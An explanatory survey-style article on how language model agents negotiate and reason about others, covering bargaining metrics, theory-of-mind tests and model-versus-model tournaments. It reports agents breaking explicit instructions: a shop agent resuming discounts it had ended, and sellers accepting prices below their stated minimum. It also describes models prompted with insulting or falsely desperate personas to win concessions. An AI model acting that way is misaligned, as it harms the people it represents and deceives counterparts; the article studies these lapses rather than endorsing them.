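# Language model agents in negotiation and social interaction: what they know and how they perform

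## How bargaining and social skill are measured in language models

A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Such models can explain how bargaining works, and people now also use them to buy, sell, settle contract terms or run a shop. A model that can explain bargaining can still do it badly. In 2025 a Claude model running a small shop in the office of its maker, Anthropic, agreed that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. It announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Researchers study how common such lapses are and what causes them, using measures taken mostly from the economics of bargaining.

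### From language model to agent

An agent is a language model that takes actions over many turns towards a goal someone has set for it. Its counterpart is whoever or whatever it interacts with, which can be a person, another model or a simple program.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build these systems. In pre-training, the model learns broad knowledge from an enormous body of data, presumably including much of what people have written about negotiation. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant or an agent. Developers train it on examples of the answers they want and apply reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they led to higher reward. The reward often depends on which answers people prefer.

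An answer that pleases the person in the chat is usually good for an assistant to give but often bad for a seller. Anthropic speculated that training as a helpful assistant had made its shop model far too willing to grant requests. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) describe a similar mismatch but attribute it to pre-training, whose objectives they think reward fluency and agreeableness. Human feedback, the more obvious source of agreeableness, comes only after pre-training. Both accounts remain hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the training.

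A model on its own only produces text. To place an order or keep track of last week's prices, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and procedures that developers build around it. For instance, the shop model had a notes tool because the full history of the shop would have exceeded the amount of text it could process at once. Some scaffolds also handle part of the strategy. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of negotiation exercises adapted from business-school courses, adds one module that tracks what the counterpart seems to want and another that plans each round. A score therefore reflects both the model and its scaffold, and an agent may score poorly only because it had no way to store notes.

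### Bargaining over one price

In the simplest case, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. Each has a reservation price, which is the most the buyer will pay or the least the seller will accept. It depends on what happens without a deal. For example, a seller with a firm offer of 60 from someone else has no reason to take less than 60. Negotiation courses call that fallback the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". In experiments, researchers usually assign the reservation prices. The prices between the two reservation prices form the bargaining zone, often called the zone of possible agreement. Neither side knows the other's limit, so neither knows how wide the zone is or whether there is one.

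Suppose the seller's minimum is 60 and the buyer's maximum is 100. The bargaining zone runs from 60 to 100, and its width, 40, is the surplus that a trade would create. If the two settle at 90, the seller gets 30 more than the minimum and the buyer pays 10 less than the maximum. The surplus share is the fraction of the zone that one side captures, so the seller has 30/40, or 75%, and the buyer 10/40, or 25%. For a seller's minimum *s*, a buyer's maximum *b* and a price *p*:

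seller's share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)

buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

If the limits are reversed, so that the seller needs at least 100 and the buyer can pay at most 60, at least one side loses at any price. This is because the two gains, *p* − *s* and *b* − *p*, always add up to *b* − *s*, which is now −40. At a price of 90, for example, the seller loses 10 and the buyer loses 30. The bargaining zone is empty, so the right result is no deal. An agent that accepts a price worse than its own reservation price commits a limit violation, and when the zone is empty every agreement involves at least one.

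The deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is misleading on its own because some negotiations have no bargaining zone, meaning no terms within both sides' limits. If 65 of 100 negotiations have a bargaining zone, roughly the mix that Bergemann and colleagues generate, an agent that never breaks its limit can close at most 65 deals with counterparts that never break theirs. An agent that accepts any terms may close more and look better. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models haggle with a programmed counterpart, therefore counts agreements separately for negotiations with and without a bargaining zone.

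Even when a deal is possible, the deal rate doesn't measure how the surplus is divided. If a failed negotiation counts as zero, an agent's average surplus share equals its deal rate multiplied by its average share in the deals it closes. An agent that closes every feasible deal at a 50% share averages 50%. One that closes only 80% of them, but at a 70% share, averages 56%. The second agent gains more for its side, but in 20% of its negotiations neither side gets any of the available surplus.

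An anchor is an opening number that pulls the final outcome towards itself. Bergemann and colleagues measure how aggressive a seller's opening is by dividing it by the seller's reservation price, so a seller who opens at 140 and would accept no less than 60 scores about 2.3. Whether the opening worked as an anchor is a separate causal question that requires comparing outcomes under different openings.

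An agent's concession rate is the fraction of its remaining room that it gives up each round. A seller asking 140 with a minimum of 60 has 80 of room, so dropping to 120 gives up a quarter of it. At a steady 25%, the seller's offers are 140, 120, 105 and 94. At 50%, they are 140, 100, 80 and 70. If the buyer from the first example accepts the fourth offer, the slower seller keeps about 84% of the surplus and the faster one 25%. But conceding slowly risks the counterpart leaving or the rounds running out.

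### Bargaining over several issues

When two parties negotiate only over price, whatever one gains the other loses. This is no longer true when they also negotiate a delivery date and a warranty, because two parties seldom care about every term in the same proportion. Each can concede terms that matter less to it in return for terms it values more, which is called logrolling. *What is Logrolling?*, a guide from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a divorcing couple in which one spouse really wants the television and the other might happily trade it for a treasured dining table.

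*Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training models for conversations of many turns, contains a case with numbers. Two parties divide three books, one hat and two balls. To the agent each book and each ball is worth 2 points and the hat nothing. To the counterpart the hat is worth 6, each ball 2 and the books nothing. Here are three ways to divide them:

| Agent receives | Counterpart receives | Agent's points | Counterpart's points | Total |
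|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 book, the hat, 1 ball | 2 books, 1 ball | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 books, 1 ball | the hat, 1 ball | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 books, 2 balls | the hat | 10 | 6 | 16 |

Starting from the split in the top row, the agent can swap the hat for two books. Neither side gives up anything it values, and both end with 8 points. An agreement is Pareto-efficient, whether or not it is fair, when no other available agreement would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The second and third rows both meet this definition. They differ only in who gets one ball, which both sides value at 2, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

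So a surplus share can mislead here. If walking away is worth nothing to either side, the agent gets two thirds of the total in the top row and only half in the middle row, even though it gets twice as many points in the middle row. Zhu and colleagues therefore report both how much of the largest possible total the pair created and how the pair divided it.

The job-offer task in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) includes issues on which the two sides have opposed preferences, issues that allow trades that benefit both, and issues on which both want the same thing. A careless negotiator can wrongly assume a conflict on the last kind and waste effort on it.

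Efficient agreements are hard to find when a negotiation covers many terms. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) uses a car purchase with ten terms. The six terms with a short list of options, such as colour and warranty, allow 810 combinations even without counting price, delivery, down payment and trade-in. One of the paper's measures is the distance between the signed contract and the nearest Pareto-efficient one. The search is even harder when the value of one term depends on another, a problem that *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) addresses.

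### Scoring a conversation

Calculating all these numbers requires a clear record of who offered what. In free conversation, "I could maybe see 85" might be an offer, a test of the other side's interest or a remark about the market. To avoid this ambiguity, Bergemann and colleagues have their agents make, accept and reject offers through formal commands that a program can read, and chat in separate, non-binding messages.

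There is no figure like a price for social skill. In a simulated social encounter, each participant may have a private goal, hidden from the other, such as borrowing money from a friend without harming the friendship. Whether the conversation served that goal is a matter of opinion, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that scores the conversation. A model judge is cheap and can rate things that a price leaves out; Zhu and colleagues use one for deception and reputation. But the scores also reflect the judge's own errors and biases, and a polite, fluent agent may score well even when it got a poor deal.

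When two language models bargain, the price depends on both of them, so a good result for one may only mean that the other was weak. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using a counterpart that follows fixed rules, including a limit that the researchers know and the agent does not. This makes it much easier to trace a bad result to the agent. However, the test is less realistic, since a rule-based seller will not take offence, invent a story or change the subject as a person might.

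### Knowing, inferring and acting

Three abilities are easy to confuse. Knowing a tactic means being able to state it, for example that a seller should not reveal the lowest price they would accept. Inferring what the counterpart wants means working it out from their offers and remarks, for example that a buyer is in a hurry or cares more about delivery than price. Acting well means choosing offers, refusals and concessions over many turns so that the outcome serves the agent's goal. An agent can explain logrolling and still misread its counterpart, or read its counterpart perfectly and still give up an item without asking for another in return.

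Cosentino and colleagues developed two measures of that last mistake. For each turn, they calculate how far the new offer moves towards what the agent believes the counterpart wants, and how far it moves towards the agent's own top priorities. An agent that hands over the hat for nothing scores only on the first measure.

The knowing-doing gap is the difference between stating or inferring the right move and making it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) uses the term for models that have the relevant knowledge but fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define a stricter version in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, which studies agents moving through a small grid. They point out that the same bad action can come from a wrong belief about the situation, a preference for a different result, or a failure to turn belief and preference into action. To isolate the third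 cause, they compare the agent's action with the best action given the agent's own estimated belief, whether or not that belief is correct.

The idea also applies to haggling. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 100 believes there is an 80% chance that the seller will accept 70, and is sure that the seller will accept 90. Ignoring later rounds, offering 70 has an expected gain of 0.8 × 30 = 24, while offering 90 yields 10. A buyer that offers 90 anyway has a gap of 14. Any error in the 80% estimate is separate from this gap. It is difficult to find out what the agent believes, because the belief a model reports when asked may not be the one it acts on when making offers.

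Zhang and colleagues instead vary what the agent is told, running the same negotiation in three versions. In the first, the agent must infer the counterpart's hidden limit, urgency and manner. In the second, it receives the correct probabilities for them, calculated from the offers and messages so far. In the third, it receives the actual values. The researchers compare all three results with those of a program that computes the best strategy against that counterpart. In an invented example, the agent earns 20 unaided, 22 with the probabilities and 30 with the actual values, while the program earns 32. Of the unaided agent's shortfall of 12, poor inference accounts for 2, uncertainty that no inference could have removed for 8, and failure to act on full information for 2.

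### Unclear goals and deliberate generosity

A seller agent that ends up with 25% of the surplus may be a bad negotiator, or its instructions may not have made clear what to maximise. "Negotiate a deal" could mean getting the best price, a fair price or a quick agreement. The shop's instructions were more definite, and Willison quotes one line of them in *Project Vend*, "Your task is to generate profits from it". But they didn't specify the period over which to measure profit, and a discount that loses money this week can pay off later if it brings customers back.

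Soft bargaining can also be deliberate. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. A Claude agent that refuses to invent a rival bid is doing what Anthropic intended, even if it gets a worse deal as a result, but it is much harder to read the document as permission to give away the user's money.

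The dictator game is one way to study generosity apart from bargaining skill. One player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, so the divider can't use giving as a tactic. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, put language models in the divider's role and caution that it is hard to isolate why a model splits the money evenly. An even split could reflect biases from training, the lack of any self-interest or goal, or a reliance on fairness as the safe answer.

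A low profit alone does not prove incompetence, since the agent may have been kind to its counterpart. Violating a limit is stronger evidence because it breaks an explicit instruction. An inefficient agreement over several issues is also stronger evidence, because kindness cannot explain wasting value that neither side receives. High profits are imperfect evidence of skill, since a weak counterpart or a few well-placed lies can produce them.

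### Kinds of evidence

Researchers test these abilities in several ways. Question-and-answer tests check whether a model can state or recognise the right move. Bargaining tournaments set models against each other over many negotiations. Simulated social encounters give the participants private goals and usually rely on a model as the judge. In other studies, a model runs a shop over a long period, or agents trade in markets on people's behalf. Some experiments change the training or the interface and check whether behaviour changes.

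## Question-and-answer tests of negotiation and social knowledge

The simplest way to find out what a model knows about bargaining is to show it a negotiation and ask questions. Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, did this with GPT-4 and five weaker models. They built 35 tasks from four public collections of negotiations in which people traded artefacts, divided books, hats and balls, shared food, water and firewood between two campsites, or settled the terms of a job. The tasks fall into four groups:

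- Comprehension covers the facts: how many items there are, what each is worth to the agent and, after the talks, who got what.
- Annotation means labelling a remark, for example as a proposal or a disagreement.
- Partner modelling means inferring what the counterpart values most and least, and how satisfied they are.
- Response generation means writing the next message.

### GPT-4 in early 2024

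GPT-4 did best overall, but it answered only 81% of the comprehension questions about the starting position correctly, even though a simple program could have read every answer off the prompt. On questions about the final deal it scored 65%, where an expert would get nearly everything right. Arithmetic was much of the problem. When asked directly how many points a campsite deal was worth, GPT-4 was right only 8% of the time. When told to reason step by step, it scored nearly 100% on the arithmetic tasks where the researchers tried this.

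GPT-4 was fairly good at identifying the counterpart's priorities. It named the most valued of the three campsite items in 79% of cases and the least valued in 75%, compared with about a third for guessing. It was much worse at judging feelings, and its estimates of how satisfied negotiators were with the deal had a correlation of only 0.3 with their own ratings.

For the writing task, five experts rated replies from 1 to 5 for coherence and for strategy. In the negotiations over books, hats and balls, GPT-4 matched people on coherence (4.47 against 4.50) but not on strategy (4.04 against 4.39). In the campsite negotiations it came close to people on both. The other models mostly did worse. In one typical failure described by Kwon and colleagues, a campsite negotiator offered to give up all the firewood because they were good at making fire, and the models' counteroffers ignored this. The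 models also tended to agree to unfair offers, and the researchers found this hard to change by rewording the prompt.

As the models received more of a conversation, they got better at naming the counterpart's priorities but worse at naming their own, even though the prompt stated their own priorities at the start.

### Reading a counterpart in 2026

Chan, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NegotiationToM*, tested models on the beliefs, desires and intentions of speakers in negotiation dialogues and found them significantly worse than people, even with step-by-step reasoning. In a typical item, the model reads a remark from a negotiation over a camping trip and must identify which of nine intentions, such as building rapport or describing a need, could explain it. *XToM* (2025) reproduces this item for its multilingual version of the test.

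More recently, in *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language model agents conduct 160 negotiations over five issues, then gave a single model 2,880 sets of questions about the fixed transcripts. Reading as one of the negotiators, the model identified the counterpart's top priority 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In each negotiation both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, but the model identified that issue only 37% of the time. Its estimates of the counterpart's walk-away value were off by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale. Its confidence was not a useful warning of errors, since it averaged 0.54 when the model had the top priority right and 0.52 when it had it wrong.

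The newer test has five issues instead of three, and in half of its negotiations the agents were allowed to misrepresent their priorities. Li and colleagues also do not name the models they used. For these reasons, the drop from 79% to 51% does not show a decline since GPT-4.

In the study's most useful experiment, the model read the same transcript twice, each time with a different private table of what the issues were worth to it. It correctly named the counterpart's top priority 67% of the time when its own priorities matched the counterpart's, and 52% of the time when they were the inverse. Since the evidence about the counterpart was identical, the 15-point difference must come from the model projecting its own preferences. Rewriting the counterpart's messages in a firmer or softer tone changed accuracy by only 5 points, and calling the counterpart senior or junior made no difference.

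It is less clear how much this knowledge helps in a negotiation. In the half of the negotiations where the model inferred priorities more accurately, the agents wasted 20.0% of the available joint value, compared with 21.3% in the other half. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a study of training small models to negotiate, found that models that predicted the counterpart's next action well tended to get better results, but that accuracy about preferences had little relationship with results. A test of priorities alone may therefore measure the less useful kind of knowledge.

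### Stating a belief and using it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people. In a classic test, a boy called Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is out. Children who understand that Maxi has a false belief say he will look in the blue cupboard.

Models such as GPT-3.5 passed tests of this kind, but they may have memorised the stories and answers, which are widely available online. Small changes to the stories also caused failures. If the cupboard doors are transparent, Maxi can see where the chocolate is, yet models often answered as if he could not. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traces many such errors to a poor grasp of the physical world, such as not inferring that someone can see into a transparent bag. The errors therefore don't necessarily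 mean that models cannot represent beliefs. Memorisation could also affect negotiation tests. Kwon and colleagues used dialogues that were already public, whereas Li and colleagues generated new scenarios.

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote new material with the help of language models and kept only the 1,147 stories that three human annotators all judged valid. Each story has two sentences. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers then ask three questions. Is Mary aware of the mould? Will she pay for the can or report it? And if she pays, was that reasonable? Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. A later revision added GPT-5:

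| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly every model here correctly answers that Mary can't see the mould, but several then answer that she will report it or that she is to blame for paying. GPT-4o's score of 15% is far below chance, so it was consistently answering as if Mary knew what the reader knows, an error similar to the projection that Li and colleagues found. On both of the harder questions, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o but worse than the older o1-preview, so scores have not risen steadily with newer models.

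Gu and colleagues then reminded models of their own answer to the awareness question. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% on behaviour and 84% on judgment, while general advice to think step by step raised it only to 77% and 39%. Even with the reminder, Llama 3.1 405B scored only 26% on judgment.

Leading models have little room to improve on the simplest questions. In their book-length survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) conclude that these models perform about as well as people on many theory-of-mind tests, but that small changes to the questions can still cause errors. The survey also describes experiments on three such tests in which accuracy tended to fall as models reasoned for longer.

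### Literal and functional theory of mind

Even the harder questions in *SimpleToM* are about someone else's behaviour, and the model has nothing at stake. A model that misjudges a counterpart's priorities in a test loses a mark, but no counterpart exploits the mistake. A model answering separate questions also has no commitments to keep, whereas a seller that has called 90 its final offer must decide on the next turn whether to hold to it. This limitation applies even to the writing task of Kwon and colleagues, because the experts rated single messages. A message that looks strategic could be the first of several needless concessions.

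Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are broken, and they distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what others will do, which they define to include inferring beliefs and intentions. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. They measure functional theory of mind by regret, the reward a player would have earned with the best possible response minus the reward it did earn.

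Their main example is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always makes the same move. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, a player that always answers with paper earns 1 per round. A player that chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round. The researchers also calculated the regret a model would have had if it had simply played the best response to its own predictions:

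| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if following its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted its partner almost perfectly but played little better than at random. The difference of 0.92 between its last two figures directly measures the knowing-doing gap. The small DeepSeek model, which its developers had trained to reason, played very well but predicted badly. Its play was also unreliable, as its regret in the same game rose to 0.91 against a partner that reacted to earlier moves.

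The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers ask for the prediction. Mixtral's 97% comes from a format close to plain text completion. Its accuracy fell to 60% when they asked for the same prediction as a question, and to 34%, about what guessing would give, when they had it reason first. In that last case, it played better than it could have by relying on its predictions. A model may therefore not have a single store of knowledge that it either uses or fails to use.

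Still, poor predictions can't fully explain the model's poor play. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what move its partner was about to make, its regret was 0.24 per round, or 0.15 when they also stressed that it should maximise its reward. Both figures are higher than the regret of the simple learning program, which had to learn the partner's habit itself.

These models are old, and the game is very simple. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4, in a simulated house. Several agents share a task, but each has private information and can send only a few messages. To succeed, an agent has to work out what its partners don't know and tell them in time. At the end, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows, so the same task gives one score for completing it and another for answering these questions.

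On a hard set of tasks, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts, yet the models answered 45% of the belief questions correctly. These two figures are measured differently, but even counting single attempts, the models completed only about 5% of the hard tasks, about 40 points below their score on the belief questions. However, the software that generated these tasks worked mainly from examples that models had already failed. On the standard set, the gap disappears or reverses for some models. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini-Flash completed 42.5% of the tasks but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions correctly.

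Of 40 failures that the researchers examined by hand, 37 came from poor handling of who knew what. The physical work was not the obstacle, because the researchers had checked that agents could complete each task when all of them had all the information. In one failure, the only agent that knew which cabinet to use told its partners after they had used up their messages and put the object on the wrong cabinet.

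### Three explanations

Van Duijn and colleagues give three possible reasons why a model that answers well may act badly: it lacks the capacity, it has the capacity but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the relevant beliefs but they don't affect how it acts.

If models lack the capacity, their good answers come from memorised material or surface patterns. Their failures on slightly altered stories fit this explanation, as does the difficulty Li and colleagues' model had in spotting shared interests. Findings about models' internal activity are harder to reconcile with it. The survey describes experiments on two small models in which researchers could tell from this activity both what a character in a story believed and what was actually true. Changing the activity changed the models' answers, so these representations affect at least what models say.

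The second explanation has the most direct support. In a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different options, GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate between the two, yet it kept choosing the option it preferred. It coordinated much better when researchers made it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. The reminders in *SimpleToM* worked the same way. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use their knowledge of other minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If so, they may not use it when haggling over a used car.

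But then a prompt that elicits the knowledge should be enough, and sometimes it isn't. Llama 3 had the partner's next move in its context and still chose badly, which fits the third explanation better. This evidence is not conclusive, because the model may instead have misread the payoffs or lost track in a long record of past rounds.

To settle the matter, researchers would have to change a model's internal belief while it plays a game that requires theory of mind but includes no questions about it, and see whether its moves change. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no one who has done this. In a negotiation, researchers would alter a buyer agent's internal estimate of the seller's minimum price and see whether its next offer changes.

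## Bargaining tournaments between models

In a tournament, models negotiate with each other many times, and researchers compare what each one gains. Unlike a wrong answer in a question-and-answer test, a bad offer reduces what the model gains.

### The first arenas

In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) built one of the early tests of this kind, proposing negotiation as a better test of agents than fixed sets of questions. In their games, two agents negotiate one or two issues, such as the rent for a flat, for up to ten rounds. Each agent has a private table of what every outcome is worth to it. During the negotiation, each agent privately notes which offers it would accept and which it thinks the other would accept.

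These notes make it possible to compare an agent's beliefs with its actions. If an agent thinks its counterpart would accept four slices of pizza but offers five, it has given away a slice it believed it could keep. On a scale where 1 means this never happened, GPT-4 scored 0.92, GPT-3.5 0.85 and Google's chat-bison 0.61.

Despite its consistency, GPT-4 reached agreement in only 28% of games against copies of itself, and most games ran close to the ten-round limit. When both sides wanted the same outcome on a single issue, its agreements gave them 99% of the possible payoff, compared with 61% for Claude 2. But when two copies had to divide two issues that they valued differently, they agreed only 5% of the time.

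The strongest negotiator against other models was GPT-3.5. In games over one disputed issue it took 61% of the payoff in the deals it closed, while GPT-4 took 46%. A month later, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, reported almost the opposite ranking. GPT-4 was the best negotiator overall on their platform, NegotiationArena, and GPT-3.5 often misunderstood the rules. The platform has three games:

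- In the price game, a seller with a production cost of 40 negotiates with a buyer who will pay at most 60.
- In the ultimatum game, one player has $100 and the two must agree how to split it, or both get nothing. The usual version allows a single offer, but here the players can make counteroffers.
- In the exchange game, one player holds 25 units of X and 5 of Y, the other holds the reverse, and each tries to maximise its total resources.

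In the price game, GPT-4 as buyer paid an average of 41 and so captured 95% of the surplus. This may reflect weak sellers as much as a strong buyer. For example, GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost for its target selling price in 20% of its price games.

A weak opponent could hurt the stronger model. In one ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered a fair split and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but ended up offering most of its money.

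### Personas and misplaced rules

Bianchi and colleagues then had GPT-4 negotiate against itself and gave the second player a persona, telling it either to insult and humiliate its opponent or to fake desperation and beg. With either persona, it won more often than GPT-4 without one. Feigned desperation raised payoffs by as much as 20%, even though a seller whose goal is the highest price has no reason to concede to a buyer who begs.

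Insults were riskier. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 playing second almost never got more than half the money without a persona, but with an insulting persona it got the larger share in 82% of games that had a winner. Its average payoff was still about $49, roughly the same as without the persona. The 82% excludes games that ended with no deal, in which neither player got any money.

In other experiments, GPT-4 used familiar rules where they didn't fit. In one, the buyer valued the item at about ten times the seller's cost. Such a buyer should accept the seller's opening price or ask for less, but GPT-4 made a counteroffer above the asking price in 41% of games, compared with 11% for an ordinary buyer. Telling it to be self-interested made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 equated negotiating with meeting in the middle, since both buyers and sellers tended to propose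 the midpoint of the last two offers.

This habit rewards extreme opening offers. If the buyer offers 40, raising the seller's ask from 100 to 140 moves the midpoint from 70 to 90.

GPT-4 also played the classic ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. It accepted almost any amount above zero, which is the textbook answer for a player who cares only about money, and it sometimes named the game in its reasoning. The researchers then added a turn, so that the second player made the final proposal and the first could only accept it or get nothing. Accepting any amount above zero is still the textbook answer, but GPT-4 became less likely to accept as the offer got smaller. It may have memorised the answer to a famous problem without being able to apply the reasoning to a slightly different one. Or low offers may have looked less fair in the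 new version, because the player receiving them had started with all the money.

### The same games with newer models

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (December 2025) reran the three games with six newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They wanted to know whether better general reasoning had made models play more alike and more rationally.

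The models played differently. In the price game, each model played 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. In the ultimatum game, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept an average of $83 of the $100 when it moved first against GPT-4.1 mini.

Sellers in the rerun still chose round numbers, so sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same price, such as 50. Opening prices also still strongly predicted final prices. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for GPT-4 in the original study. In the rerun it was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, each playing against itself. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher opening price always led to a higher final price. Buyers generally got only small reductions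 from the opening price.

Both studies interpret these correlations as anchoring, but neither correlation proves it. In the original study, sellers with higher costs had reason both to open higher and to settle higher. Ríos and colleagues adjusted for this by measuring every price as a position within the bargaining zone, but this adjustment can itself produce a correlation. Suppose every seller opened at 60 and every pair settled at 50. If the seller's limit is 20 and the buyer's is 60, the opening is at 100% of the zone and the settlement at 75%. If the limits are 40 and 80, they are at 50% and 25%. The adjusted prices rise and fall together even though the actual prices are always the same. The sellers did favour a few round numbers, so this could account for part of the result. To measure anchoring properly, researchers would have to choose the opening price at random and keep everything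 else the same.

The rerun did not repeat the experiments with personas, so it cannot show whether newer models still give in to begging.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues published in April 2026 shows in more detail how models bargain over a price. It included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model played as buyer and as seller against every model, including itself, for a total of 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. A bargaining zone existed for only 400 of these products.

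The seller posted a price, the buyer responded, and the two took turns for up to ten rounds. Either could look up the product's past high and low prices or walk away. Binding offers were separate from chat messages.

All agents received the same instructions, which included expert tactics, so a lack of guidance does not explain poor bargaining. The agents were told to open aggressively, make smaller concessions as the talks went on, use precise numbers and leave if the terms were bad. They also had to calculate their gain before deciding and were forbidden to agree to a deal at a loss.

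The results still varied widely. In this table, the share per deal is the average share of the surplus in successful negotiations. The overall share also includes failed negotiations, counted as zero. Both measures cover only products with a bargaining zone.

| Model | Buyer's share per deal | Buyer's overall share | Seller's share per deal | Seller's overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
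| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Although o3 took a large share, it also had the highest deal rate in both roles, 98.0% as buyer and 95.6% as seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded 55% of its remaining room per round, faster than any other seller.

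The high opening left o3 room to concede quickly. If a seller with a minimum of 100 opens at 304 and each time gives up 55% of the gap between its price and its minimum, its next two offers are 192 and 141. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the slowest seller to concede, at 43%, and from an opening of 210 that rate gives offers of 163 and 136. After two concessions, the faster conceder is still asking for more, even though its price has fallen by more than half. A high concession rate is therefore not a sign of weak bargaining unless the opening offer is also known.

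As a buyer, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up 67% of its remaining bargaining room per round, more than any other buyer, and its negotiations were the shortest, at 5.7 rounds on average. It captured the smallest share of the surplus and had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4%. When it bought from o3, it kept only 11.6% of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that an accommodating buyer reveals what it is willing to pay, which lets the seller charge accordingly.

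Flash's fast concessions explain its poor prices better than they explain its failed deals. The researchers calculated concession rates only for negotiations that ended in a valid agreement, so the 67% figure excludes the talks that Flash failed to close. Those failures may have more to do with walking away early than with generosity. The tournament also can't show that fast concession caused the low share, because it included only five models, which differ in many other ways. As a seller, Flash performed about as well as GPT-4.1.

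Flash also did worse with cheap products. As a buyer, it kept 17% of the surplus when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 30% when it was in the highest, where bargaining zones tend to be wider. The share for o3 was between 44% and 50% in every fifth. An average over mostly expensive products would have overstated Flash's overall performance.

#### Deals at a loss

When a deal was possible, every model broke its limits less than 1% of the time. For the 200 products without a bargaining zone, buyers almost never broke their limits. Sellers did so more often, and almost all of these violations came against o3. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%.

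These percentages correspond to 23 and 19 negotiations out of 200. Averaged over all five opponents, the two models' violation rates as sellers were 2.3% and 1.9%, which is also 23 and 19 negotiations, but out of 1,000. So both models broke their limits as sellers only when o3 was the buyer.

The sellers' instructions gave their minimum price, a rule against going below it, and a procedure for checking. Sales below that price are therefore strong evidence of a gap between what the models know and what they do, though the gap appears only under pressure from a capable counterpart. But the instructions also encouraged agents to explore bonuses and bundles, which the scoring ignores, so some sellers may have thought that an extra made up for the low price.

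#### How current the results are

All five models date from 2025. Agents have since done better against people. Zhu and colleagues, who built *PieArena*, announced in *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs* that their agents outperform trained business students. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compared 216 people with several leading language models in the same trading games. People and models earned a similar total surplus, but the models traded more conservatively. Both earned less than a specialised statistical program, which made aggressive proposals that others often rejected.

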